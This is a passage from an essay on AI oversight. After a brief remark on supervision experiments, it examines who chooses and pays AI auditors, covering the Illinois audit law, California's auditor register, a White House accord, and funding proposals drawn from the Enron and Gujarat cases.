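Engels and colleagues studied games with clear winners, so their ratings are only a rough guide to real supervision. A supervision success rate of one in two would be alarming for a system that could do great harm in a single attempt, but it may be tolerable for ordinary work, where a supervisor who catches half the faults can change the training or withdraw the system. The judges in the experiments also faced no commercial pressure, and all of them tried to get the right answer. The fraud cases suggest that real supervisors may not always do so.

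### Who chooses and pays the AI auditor?

California and New York already required large AI developers to publish safety plans, but neither had a clear way to verify that developers followed them, according to the law firm Akerman. Illinois went further in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the act takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

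The Illinois act sets rules on the auditor's access and on reporting and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). This improves on voluntary testing, where the developer can refuse access or keep the findings private. But the developer still hires the auditor, as Enron hired Andersen, and also writes much of the standard. A financial auditor checks accounts against rules that somebody else has written, while the Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety plan. The plan must cover certain subjects, including cybersecurity, but a cautious plan will be harder to comply with than a vague one.

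Industry lobbyists had urged lawmakers to adopt the state model as a "de facto" national standard, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Companies may prefer one demanding rule to fifty different ones, so their support does not show that the act is weak, but it does suggest that they did not expect the auditors to be a serious threat.

California focused on the auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that set standards for outside audits and assessments of AI, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). One of them, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an early version that would have auditors enrol with a state agency and meet minimum standards. A March 2026 version also barred conflicts of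 interest and had the agency handle reports of misconduct, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*.

The rules in the 2025 text, as summarised by the California State Assembly, applied only to audits required by state law, so they would not have covered an audit that a developer commissioned voluntarily. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out that California's safety law for the largest developers, unlike the Illinois act, does not require an annual audit. A register can exclude an auditor who behaves badly, but it cannot by itself stop a company from choosing the most lenient auditor on it.

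On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on AI. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, all of which Enron had. The accord is not legally binding, and Trump said he would appoint somebody to oversee it. The reported terms do not stop a company from choosing and paying its own auditor.

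Raji and colleagues favour letting a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, an industry levy and a pool run by a regulator as possible sources of funding, but recommend none of them because there is so little evidence. They do recommend a body modelled on the PCAOB to supervise auditors of AI, although the PCAOB is shrinking.

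The best evidence is still the pollution trial in Gujarat, which paid auditors centrally and had a second team repeat measurements. Repeat measurement suits AI testing unusually well because a second team can rerun a developer's reported tests on the same model at modest cost, whereas nobody can repeat a year of Enron's trading. The second team would need the exact version that the developer tested, which only the developer can supply.
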